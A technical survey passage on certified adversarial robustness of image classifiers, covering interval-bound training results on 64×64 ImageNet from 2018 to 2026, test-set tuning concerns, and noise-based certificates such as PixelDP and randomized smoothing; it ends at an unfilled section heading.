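Gowal and colleagues compared three ways of training. They attacked each network with PGD at radius 1/255 and reported error rates on 10,000 validation images, a fifth of the validation set.

| Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
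| Interval bounds | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the accuracies.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0.00% | none obtained |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 48.48% | 29.97% | none obtained |
| Interval bounds | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

For the ordinary network, PGD found an adversarial example for every image by changing each colour value by at most one grey level. The network's true robust accuracy at this radius is therefore zero, and no certificate is needed to show this.

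The interval-trained network classified 1,596 images correctly. PGD attacks succeeded on 684 of these, interval bounds certified 613, and the remaining 299 are undecided. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 6.13% and 9.12%. Even the lower figure is 61 times the 0.1% that a constant classifier would get. If the sample had ten images per class, the certified images came from at least 62 classes, so the network recognised more than a few easy kinds of object.

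Interval training lowered clean accuracy by 35 points, more than two-thirds of what the ordinary network had, while adversarial training lowered it by less than three. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, as an earlier table showed, certified training had lowered accuracy by only about half a point. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 13 points at radius 2/255 and 34 points at 8/255, so training for a radius of one grey level on ImageNet lowered accuracy about as much as training for eight on CIFAR-10.

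The adversarially trained network is probably the more robust of the two. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 29.97%, but it would fall below 9.12% only if PGD had missed adversarial examples on about 70% of the images that withstood the attack. That would be surprising, because on the MNIST network that Raghunathan and colleagues verified, PGD had missed them on at most a tenth of such images.

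A user who wanted the best classifier in 2018 would therefore have had little reason to choose the certified one. Gowal and colleagues acknowledged that their results looked poor beside those of the best ordinary ImageNet networks, which by then had a 16.1% error rate on full-size photographs. They presented the experiment as evidence that interval training could scale to a network and dataset of this size, and the 6.13% result is convincing evidence of that.

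### The missing exact check

Gowal and colleagues calculated certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with an exact solver. They did this for fairness, because training with one verification method tends to produce networks that only that method can certify. On ImageNet they used interval bounds alone, because an exact solver was too slow for the network.

The size of each problem was a more serious obstacle for the solver than the number of images. The solver would have been useful only for the 299 undecided images, which would have taken about two days at the usual limit of ten minutes each. But if just 1% of the 1.8 million ReLUs were undecided, each problem would involve 18,000 binary choices, with up to 999 rival classes to rule out. The solver would probably have run out of time on most of the images.

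An exact answer could have raised the certified accuracy by at most 2.99 points, to 9.12%, because the network misclassified all the other images under the PGD attack. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to the training and not to the looseness of the final check. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the solver closed 55% of the gap between the interval bound and the PGD result at radius 2/255, and 15% at 8/255. The same proportions on ImageNet would put the certified accuracy between 6.6% and 7.8%, but that is a guess based on two much smaller networks.

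## Later certified training on downscaled ImageNet

Between 2018 and 2026, certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 rose from 6.13% to 14.12%, and clean accuracy rose from 15.96% to 28.62%. More than half of the gain in certified accuracy came from training on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds, then using a stronger verifier for the final proof.

### Bounding the loss in one pass

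In 2020, Xu and colleagues removed the extra computation per class from CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation only for the final margins. Their technique, loss fusion, replaces the 999 margin bounds with a single bound on the training loss.

Write d_i = z_i − z_y for the amount by which rival i's logit exceeds the true one. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + S), where S is the sum of e^(d_i) over all rivals, so an upper limit on S also gives one on the loss. Suppose intervals show that d_i lies between l_i and u_i. The exponential function curves upwards, so between these limits it never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values:

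e^(d_i) ≤ a_i·d_i + c_i.

Summing these lines gives a single linear function of the last hidden layer, so the verifier needs one backward substitution per image, however many classes there are.

Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose there are two rivals, with d₁ = h and d₂ = −h, where h is a hidden unit between −1 and 1. Bounding each rival separately allows d₁ and d₂ to equal 1 at the same time, which gives a loss bound of 1.86. In the fused sum the two slopes cancel, and the bound is 1.41, the true maximum.

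However, the tightness of the straight lines depends on the interval limits that define them, and with wide limits the fused bound can be looser than 999 separate ones. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, left loss fusion out on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it. This was feasible because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. On 64×64 ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with 16.23% clean and 8.73% certified accuracy. Clean accuracy was almost the same as in the 2018 result, but certified accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

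### Smaller starting weights and shorter schedules

Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked the slow start of interval training. A Gaussian weight with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so a unit with n inputs multiplies the half-width of an interval by about nσ√(2/π), and a ReLU then roughly halves the result. The intervals keep a constant width if

σ = √(2π)/n.

This gives an initial weight standard deviation of 0.0017 in the 160-channel layers of the 2018 network, where n is 1,440. The usual √(2/n) gives 0.037, which made intervals grow about 21-fold per layer.

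Shi and colleagues combined small starting weights with BatchNorm, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images. Early in training, they also penalized intervals that grew too fast and layers where active and inactive ReLUs were out of balance. These changes let them drop the gradual shift from the ordinary to the worst-case loss and shorten the schedule.

They did not test on 64×64 ImageNet, but De Palma and colleagues later did, using the earlier paper's Tiny ImageNet schedule. The radius reached its target after 21 passes through the data, and training ended after 80. The 2018 run spent 80 of its 160 passes increasing the radius.

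On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, Shi and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 17.87% with intervals and 17.93% with CROWN-IBP, so the linear relaxation had almost no advantage left. Dropping the shift between losses may have been a mistake, though. Kaulen and colleagues retuned interval training and found that it did better with more weight on the ordinary loss. They concluded that the shift matters for CROWN-IBP too.

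### Units that cannot amplify a perturbation

Another approach changes the network so that it needs no bounds at all. An ℓ∞-distance unit outputs

u(x) = max_i |x_i − w_i| + b.

If each input changes by at most ε, each term inside the maximum also changes by at most ε, and so does the output. In a network built entirely from such units, each logit therefore changes by at most ε, and the difference between two logits by at most 2ε. At radius 1/255, a single run of the network is enough to certify any correctly classified image with a margin above 2/255, or about 0.0078.

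These networks are hard to train because only the largest term affects a unit's output, so the gradient reaches one input at a time. SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, sorts the terms by size and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. For example, terms of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an output of 0.65. Changing every term by at most ε still changes the output by at most ε, but all three inputs receive a gradient.

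SortNet reached 9.54% certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet, with 14.79% clean accuracy. It outperforms ReLU networks at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy was 40.39%, about five points higher than the best ReLU network in De Palma and colleagues' comparison, but at 2/255 several ReLU networks beat it by more than five points.

### Small boxes around attacked images

Interval bounds over the full radius are loose, and a single attacked image says nothing about the images around it. SABR, a 2023 method by Mark Müller and colleagues, propagates intervals over a small box near the attacked image. A setting λ between 0 and 1 fixes the size of the box:

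1. Attack the training image x within the radius ε, giving x_adv.
2. Move x_adv just far enough towards x that every value is within (1 − λ)ε of the original.
3. Put a box of half-width λε around the result, so that the box stays inside the allowed region.
4. Compute the worst-case loss over the box with intervals.

If a colour value is 100 grey levels, the radius is one level, and the attack raises the value to 101, then with λ = 0.1 the centre moves to 100.9 and the box runs from 100.8 to 101, a tenth of the full interval. Training on narrower intervals pushes the network less strongly towards small weights. The training loss is no longer an upper bound on the true worst case, because a worse image may lie outside the box. The certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the full region after training.

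Müller and colleagues argued that SABR succeeded because its small box was likely to contain the worst-case image. De Palma and colleagues found evidence against this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. They trained SABR over a radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie well outside the region they later verified, yet SABR's certified accuracy was slightly better than the published score.

### Expressive losses

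De Palma and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation for why such mixtures work. Let L_adv be the loss on an attacked image and L_ver the worst-case loss from interval bounds. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if, for α between 0 and 1,

- L_α is never below L_adv or above L_ver;
- L_α increases continuously with α;
- L_0 = L_adv and L_1 = L_ver.

Changing a single setting then shifts training from adversarial to fully certified. SABR satisfies the definition, with λ as α. De Palma and colleagues built three deliberately simple examples to test whether the property matters more than the particular method. The "IBP" in their names stands for interval bound propagation.

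- MTL-IBP averages the two losses: L_α = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver.
- CC-IBP averages the margins first, giving weight 1 − α to the attacked margins and α to their interval lower limits, and then computes the loss.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, so L_α = L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α.

Suppose an image has two rival classes. Under attack, their logits are 0.8 and 1.2 below the true class's logit, but under the interval bounds they could be as much as 3 and 2 above it. Then L_adv = log(1 + e^(−0.8) + e^(−1.2)) = 0.56 and L_ver = log(1 + e³ + e²) = 3.35.

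| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.35 |

The worst-case loss is six times as large as the attacked loss, so even at α = 0.05 it contributes 0.17 of MTL-IBP's 0.70, about a quarter. De Palma and colleagues proved that, with cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as each of the other two at the same α. The same α therefore has a different effect in each of the three methods, and Exp-IBP usually needs a larger one.

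MTL-IBP resembles the 2018 loss, which also averaged an ordinary and a worst-case loss, but it uses an attacked image instead of the original, and its α stays constant during training and has to be tuned. The attack was essential at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 62.67% of test images with a one-step attack and 36.09% without it, although De Palma and colleagues had raised α to make the network trained without the attack easier to verify. At 8/255, where interval bounds dominate the training, leaving out the attack lowered the certified share by less than two points.

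The 64×64 ImageNet experiments used a seven-layer network, a one-step attack and α = 0.05. Training with MTL-IBP took about four days on one GPU. The verifier first used intervals and CROWN. It then ran branch and bound on the remaining images for up to 1,800 seconds each, but could stop early if a proof seemed unlikely.

| Loss | Certified by intervals alone | Intervals and CROWN | With branch and bound |
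|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |
| Exp-IBP | 0.19% | 11.42% | 13.30% |

Interval bounds alone certified 6.13% of images in 2018, but on the Exp-IBP network they certify only about 95 of the 50,000 validation images, not many more than the 50 a constant classifier would get. The new networks need a tighter verifier because training only partly tightened their interval bounds. CROWN provides most of the gain, and all three networks exceed SortNet's 9.54% even without branch and bound.

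De Palma and colleagues report improvements over earlier work of at least 3.39 points in clean accuracy and 2.33 points in certified accuracy. These figures compare CC-IBP, the weakest of their three methods, with the best earlier scores, which were CROWN-IBP's for clean accuracy and SortNet's for certified accuracy. This is a stricter comparison than one with any single earlier network. Exp-IBP beat SortNet by 7.94 points in clean accuracy and 3.76 points in certified accuracy.

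They also tuned SABR on the same task and obtained 20.33% clean and 12.39% certified accuracy, between MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, they reduced SABR's λ from 0.4 to 0.01, penalised large weights more heavily, and obtained 25.85% certified accuracy, compared with 20.46% in the original SABR paper. These results support their view that careful tuning matters more than the choice among expressive losses.

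Exp-IBP's lead on 64×64 ImageNet is weak evidence that it is the best of the four. Branch and bound took so much computation that De Palma and colleagues tried it only on networks with α of at least 0.05, and this limit favoured Exp-IBP, whose loss is lowest at a given α. They suspected that smaller values of α would work better for the other losses.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

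Adversarial training remained far ahead on accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues cite a full-size ImageNet network by Singh and colleagues that kept 57.70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255, four times the radius used for certificates on small images. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this advantage by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate an already trained teacher. In both, the teacher was adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

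De Palma introduced CC-Dist in February 2026. It adds a penalty to CC-IBP for each unit in the last hidden layer, equal to the squared distance from the teacher's value on the original image to the farther end of a narrow range for the student's value. For example, suppose the teacher's value is 2.0, the student's value under attack is 1.6, and interval bounds put the student's value between 0.5 and 3.5. With α = 0.05, each end of the range is 95% of the attacked value plus 5% of the corresponding interval bound, so the range is 1.545 to 1.695. The penalty is then 0.455² ≈ 0.21, compared with 2.25 if the full interval were used.

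De Palma trained six networks with each method on 64×64 ImageNet and gave the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the averages.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 26.41% ± 0.95 | 16.75% ± 0.52 | 13.56% ± 0.15 |
| CC-Dist | 28.62% ± 0.94 | 18.35% ± 0.69 | 14.12% ± 0.19 |

The teacher added 2.2 points of clean accuracy and about half a point of certified accuracy. The CC-IBP row shows a larger gain over the earlier experiments, where the same loss reached only 19.62% clean and 11.87% certified accuracy even though the verifier had three times as long. Better training settings must explain most of that difference, as De Palma and colleagues had predicted.

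The teacher is nearly impossible to certify. On the first 500 test images, the verifier certified none for the teacher and 5.6% for one of the students. A student that averages 14% overall would almost never score so low on 500 random images, so the first 500 are evidently unusual. The dataset may list its images class by class, so that the first 500 cover only ten classes.

AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares the final probabilities instead of the hidden units. It replaces the attacked loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. This gives the gap between the student's logits a finite target, whereas with an ordinary label the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. If the teacher gives one dog breed a probability of 60% and another 30%, the ideal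 gap between the student's two logits is log(60/30) = 0.69.

On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy, against 43.78% and 27.88% for CC-Dist. The methods trade off clean and certified accuracy differently, and the certified gap is only 31 of 10,000 images. When both methods used the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 27.68% and CC-Dist's was 23.57%. But the settings came from AD-CERT, and CC-Dist scored four points below its published result, so unsuitable settings or a worse teacher probably account for much of the gap.

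### Scores on 64×64 ImageNet

All the scores are for an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The 2018 result covers 10,000 validation images.

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Interval bounds | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 14.79% | 9.54% |
| 2023 | CC-IBP | 19.62% | 11.87% |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 20.15% | 12.13% |
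| 2023 | SABR, tuned by De Palma and colleagues | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, new runs | 26.41% | 13.56% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Until 2022, certified accuracy rose while clean accuracy stayed near 15%. Since then, clean accuracy has nearly doubled and certified accuracy has risen by about half. The share of correctly classified images that are also certified has fallen from 65% with SortNet to 49% with CC-Dist.

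### Methods tested only on Tiny ImageNet

The list is short because many experiments stop at Tiny ImageNet. The published SABR results do, as do those of STAPS, a 2023 refinement that trains the first part of a network with intervals and the rest with attacks. So do the main experiments of AD-CERT and of Kaulen and colleagues.

Besides CC-Dist, De Palma tested distillation with SABR, MTL-IBP and an older method, but left out 64×64 ImageNet for all three, citing the computation required. This probably explains the other omissions too. Training CC-IBP took 18 hours on Tiny ImageNet and 91 hours on 64×64 ImageNet, which also has a validation set five times as large to verify.

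Comparing methods fairly multiplies this work, because each method needs its own settings. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, implemented the main methods in one code library and searched a grid of settings for each, with up to 250 trials. It showed that many published networks had been poorly tuned. With CTBench's settings, for example, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose from 26.09% to 27.73%. Kaulen and colleagues object that the benchmark chose settings for a single trade-off, which often favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy fell from 37.56% to 35.97%.

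### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single network per method is a poor basis for comparison, since a method can look better only because its developers chose a different balance between clean and certified accuracy. They instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

For every method and dataset, an automatic search trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. It varied about a dozen settings together, including the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius and the strength of the attack. To save time, the search used fast incomplete verifiers. The α,β-CROWN verifier then checked the best networks, with 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet for one network from each front.

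| Method | Original publication | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.80% / 30.45% |

SABR's certified accuracy rose more than eight points above its originally published result without any change to the method. Differences in tuning had caused most of its large deficit to MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and Kaulen and colleagues concluded that progress at larger radii has stalled. At small radii, the methods that combine attacks with interval bounds kept a clear lead.

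Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the settings behind the scores in the last column on the same images they used for the final test, as most researchers in this field do. De Palma and colleagues did so too, and called it seemingly standard practice. Some settings do well on a particular set of images by luck, so selecting the best score overstates how well the network will do on new images.

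To test this, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images held out for tuning, and used the test images only at the end. The fronts tuned on held-out images were worse than those tuned on the test set, everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. They compare the fronts in plots and do not give a single number for the difference. Some of the difference may also come from having less training data, because the networks never train on the held-out fifth.

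An experiment by De Palma and colleagues roughly shows how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy when the search is narrow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they chose α for CC-IBP from five values using held-out images, then retrained on the whole training set. The network reached 79.95% clean and 63.70% certified accuracy, compared with 80.09% and 63.78% for their version tuned on the test set, so the inflation was at most about a tenth of a point. But they chose only α this way and kept other settings from the earlier tuning. A search over a dozen settings and 300 networks has many more chances to find a combination that scores well by luck.

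Kaulen and colleagues ran no experiments on 64×64 ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues' scores there are probably too high as well, since they tuned on the 50,000 validation images, but the effect should be smaller than on CIFAR-10. The standard error is about 0.15 points for a network that certifies 13% of 50,000 images, compared with about 0.48 points for one that certifies 64% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good networks typically inflates the score by two or three times the standard error, which is up to about half a point on 64×64 ImageNet. That could change the order of CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, which lie within 0.52 points of each other, but it could not explain the rise from 9.54% to 13.30%.

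Too little tuning probably distorts the table more than tuning on the wrong images does. The new settings for CC-IBP added 1.7 points of certified accuracy and 6.8 points of clean accuracy, and nobody has published a similar retuning of the 2018 and 2020 methods on this task. Part of the apparent progress since then may therefore come from better tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, however, retuning improved both old and new methods, and MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy over interval training grew from 8.2 to 9.7 points. The radius was the same there, so the mixed losses would probably keep their advantage after retuning on 64×64 ImageNet too.

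Checking this with the same search would require 300 training runs for each method. At four days per network on the graphics processor that De Palma and colleagues used, those runs would take more than three years, before any verification. Verification can be shortened. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found the same fronts when they reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, which lowered the total for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Using fewer training runs gave worse fronts, because the fronts were still improving at the end of the search.

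## Noise-based certificates at full resolution

Certified training on ImageNet has mostly used small images because it has to bound every unit of the network. Adding random noise avoids most of that work. If a classifier averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image, a small change to the image can shift the average only slightly, however large the network is. This method first produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs in 2018.

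### PixelDP and differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced the method, PixelDP, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results from a database without exposing any one person's record. A program meets the standard by adding enough noise that changing one record barely alters the probability of any result. PixelDP treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

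Let A(x) be the output of a noisy network on image x. For perturbations up to size L, the network is differentially private with parameters τ and β (usually written ε and δ) if, for every set S of outputs and every image x′ within L of x,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^τ · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + β.

The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1. The expected value of such a score is the area under the curve P(score > t) as t runs from 0 to 1, and the inequality holds at every t. The expected score s therefore satisfies the same kind of limit:

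s(x) ≤ e^τ · s(x′) + β.

The limit also holds with x and x′ exchanged. An attacker can therefore push a class's expected score s no lower than (s − β)/e^τ and no higher than e^τ·s + β. The image has a certificate if the top class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound.

For example, suppose the top class has an expected score of 0.92 and its only rival has 0.08. With τ = 1 and β = 0.05, the values Lecuyer and colleagues used to build their networks, the top score cannot fall below 0.32 and the rival's cannot rise above 0.27, so the prediction is certified. With scores of 0.88 and 0.12, the limits are 0.31 and 0.38, so the prediction is not certified. In this two-class case, certification requires a top score above about 0.90.

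To make the network private for perturbations of ℓ2 size L, it is enough to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = L · √(2 ln(1.25/β)) / τ,

provided that τ is at most 1. For τ = 1 and β = 0.05, σ is 2.54 times L. After training, the noise level is fixed, and the certification procedure looks for the largest L at which an image still passes, which may involve other values of τ and β. The limit on τ puts a low ceiling on the result. Even if the top class has a perfect expected score of 1, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.57σ.

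Nobody can compute the expected scores of a deep network exactly, so PixelDP estimates them by running the network many times with fresh noise, then widens each estimate by a confidence margin that holds for all classes at once. The certificate is probabilistic only because of this sampling. The term β adds no further chance of failure, because the limits on the scores already account for it in full.

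### PixelDP on ImageNet

The privacy guarantee holds for any computation after the noise, so only the layers before the noise need analysis. These layers could enlarge a perturbation before the noise can mask it. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early, either to the image itself or after the first layer.

For ImageNet, they added the noise after the first convolutional layer of an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input. They constrained that layer so that it could not increase the ℓ2 size of a perturbation. They then placed the autoencoder in front of Inception-v3, a pretrained Google network, and trained Inception for another 20,000 steps while keeping the autoencoder fixed, so they did not have to train a large network from scratch.

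Each image was 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. The table gives the results for three networks, each built for a different ℓ2 perturbation size L. The noise levels and the ceilings follow from the formulas above.

| L | Noise σ | Highest possible radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | none | 77.5% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 68.3% | 59% at radius 0.09 |
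| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 57.7% | 40% at radius 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.45 | 37.7% | shown only in a plot |

The network with the least noise lost 9.2 points of clean accuracy and kept a certified accuracy of 59%, hundreds of times better than chance. However, the radius is only 0.09, at which an attacker can change about 530 of the image's colour values (0.2%) by one grey level each.

Attacks suggest that the networks were much more robust than their certificates guaranteed. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images and averaged the attack's gradients over 20 noise draws, so that the randomness would not hide the adversarial examples. With perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, the ordinary Inception network's accuracy fell to 11%, while the network built for L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, the ordinary network's accuracy was 0% and the L = 0.1 network's was 30%. Part of the gap between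 certified and measured robustness could be due to weak attacks, but later work showed that the certificates were loose.

Training with noise takes hardly any extra time. On CIFAR-10, a training step took 0.66 seconds instead of 0.65. Training without noise reduced certified accuracy to almost zero, because the network never learned to recognise noisy images. Prediction is slower. Certifying an image typically took 300 noise draws and 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single run.

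### Which certificate came first

PixelDP and the interval-bound network both have a claim to the first certified robustness on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues posted the first version of their PixelDP paper in February 2018. They presented PixelDP as the first certified defence they knew of that scaled to ImageNet and worked with any architecture. When Gowal and colleagues published the interval-bound result that October, they wrote that no other work had formally demonstrated robustness to norm-bounded perturbations on ImageNet, even small ones.

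PixelDP's ℓ2 perturbations are also norm-bounded, so Gowal and colleagues' October claim is too broad, unless the ImageNet experiment was added late to the PixelDP paper, which Lecuyer and colleagues revised before its publication in 2019. Gowal and colleagues may have been thinking only of deterministic proofs about a single network, because their survey of earlier work covers networks trained for an exact solver and networks trained on a computed bound, but not noise-based defences.

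| | PixelDP | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the classifier | 299×299 | 56×56 crops of 64×64 images |
| Norm and radius | ℓ2, 0.09 | ℓ∞, 1/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 68.3% | 15.96% |
| Certified accuracy | 59% | 6.13% |
| Guarantee | probabilistic | deterministic |
| Certified classifier | average over noise draws | one network, run once |

The two certified accuracies are not comparable because the certificates use different norms. In the ℓ∞ norm, PixelDP's radius covers 0.04 of a grey level, while the interval certificates cover a whole level. In the ℓ2 norm, the interval certificates cover a radius of 0.004, less than a twentieth of PixelDP's.

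PixelDP was the first method to certify above-chance accuracy on ImageNet, and it did so at full resolution. The interval-bound network was the first to do so with deterministic certificates and the first to cover an ℓ∞ radius of one grey level, but it used downscaled images. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (February 2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter credit PixelDP with the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. They also describe noise-based methods as the only certified defences yet shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, which is consistent with the interval result at 64×64.

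### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing is Cohen and colleagues' name for the same general technique, which they separated from differential privacy. Their version adds noise directly to the pixels and counts votes instead of averaging scores. Let f be any classifier, which they call the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for a noisy copy:

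g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c).

Suppose f chooses class A for a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other class has a share above p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The other classes together have a share of 1 − p_A, so p_B cannot be larger than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B, and writing p for p_A, gives the simpler, one-sided form that they used in practice:

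R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If σ = 0.5 and at least 99% of the noisy copies get the label A, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at 90% and to 0.13 at 60%. At 50% or less, the one-sided form gives no certificate.

The one-sided form understates the certified radius when the remaining votes are spread over many classes, which could easily happen with 1,000 of them. If the top class has 45% of the votes and the next has 20%, the two-sided form gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, while the one-sided form gives no certificate. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes usually went to a single runner-up, in which case the two forms nearly agree.

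### Why the theorem holds

The proof is a worst-case argument over base classifiers. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and for a fixed perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The theorem assumes only that the base classifier f answers A on at least a share p of the original cloud. Of all classifiers that meet this condition, the worst is the one that answers A least often on the shifted cloud. If even that classifier answers A on more than half of the shifted cloud, then so does f, and the majority vote at x + δ is still A.

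The worst classifier answers A at points that are common in the original cloud but rare in the shifted one. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

exp( (δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and assigns class A behind it and another class in front. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from.

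For the region behind the boundary to contain a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of x. Moving the image by δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of A votes drops to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a perturbation of size 1 could reduce the share of A votes from 99% to 63% in the worst case, and one of size 1.16 could reduce it to 50%.

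A classifier with such a flat boundary can exist, so no method could certify a larger radius from p and σ alone. Cohen and colleagues call the guarantee tight in this sense. PixelDP's guarantee is much looser. For an expected score of 0.90 and noise of σ = 0.25, its privacy argument gives a radius of about 0.1, while the new formula, which also holds for expected scores, gives about 0.32.

For a particular network, the true radius may be far larger than R. For example, a classifier with a single input could output "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. With smoothing at σ = 1, 46% of the noisy copies of zero land in the "no" interval, and fewer do for any other input. The smoothed classifier therefore always outputs "yes" and is robust at every radius, but the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at zero, because the vote at a single point can't rule out a flat boundary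 nearby.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They showed that moving an image by a distance d changes the transformed vote share, Φ⁻¹(p), by at most d/σ, even if the base classifier's own output changes abruptly. The vote share p stays above one half as long as Φ⁻¹(p) stays positive, which again gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

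### Estimating the vote

The theorem needs a value for p, and for a neural network this has to come from sampling. Cohen and colleagues certified each image in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower limit on the candidate's true share p that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
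4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies because a class that wins in a small sample often has a larger share of the votes there than its true share, so reusing that sample would make the confidence limit too high. Abstentions count as failures when researchers calculate certified accuracy.

The candidate needs about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to establish that p is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16 from the earlier example when σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.91. This is the largest radius that can be certified for any image at this noise level and sample size, however robust the classifier is. At the same noise level, the maximum is 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 2.17 with a million.

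Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so Cohen and colleagues call their certified accuracies "approximate" and give a formula for correcting them. For a result of 49% on 500 images, the formula gives a lower bound of 48.2% on the true certified accuracy on those images, with 99% confidence.

### The 2019 ImageNet results

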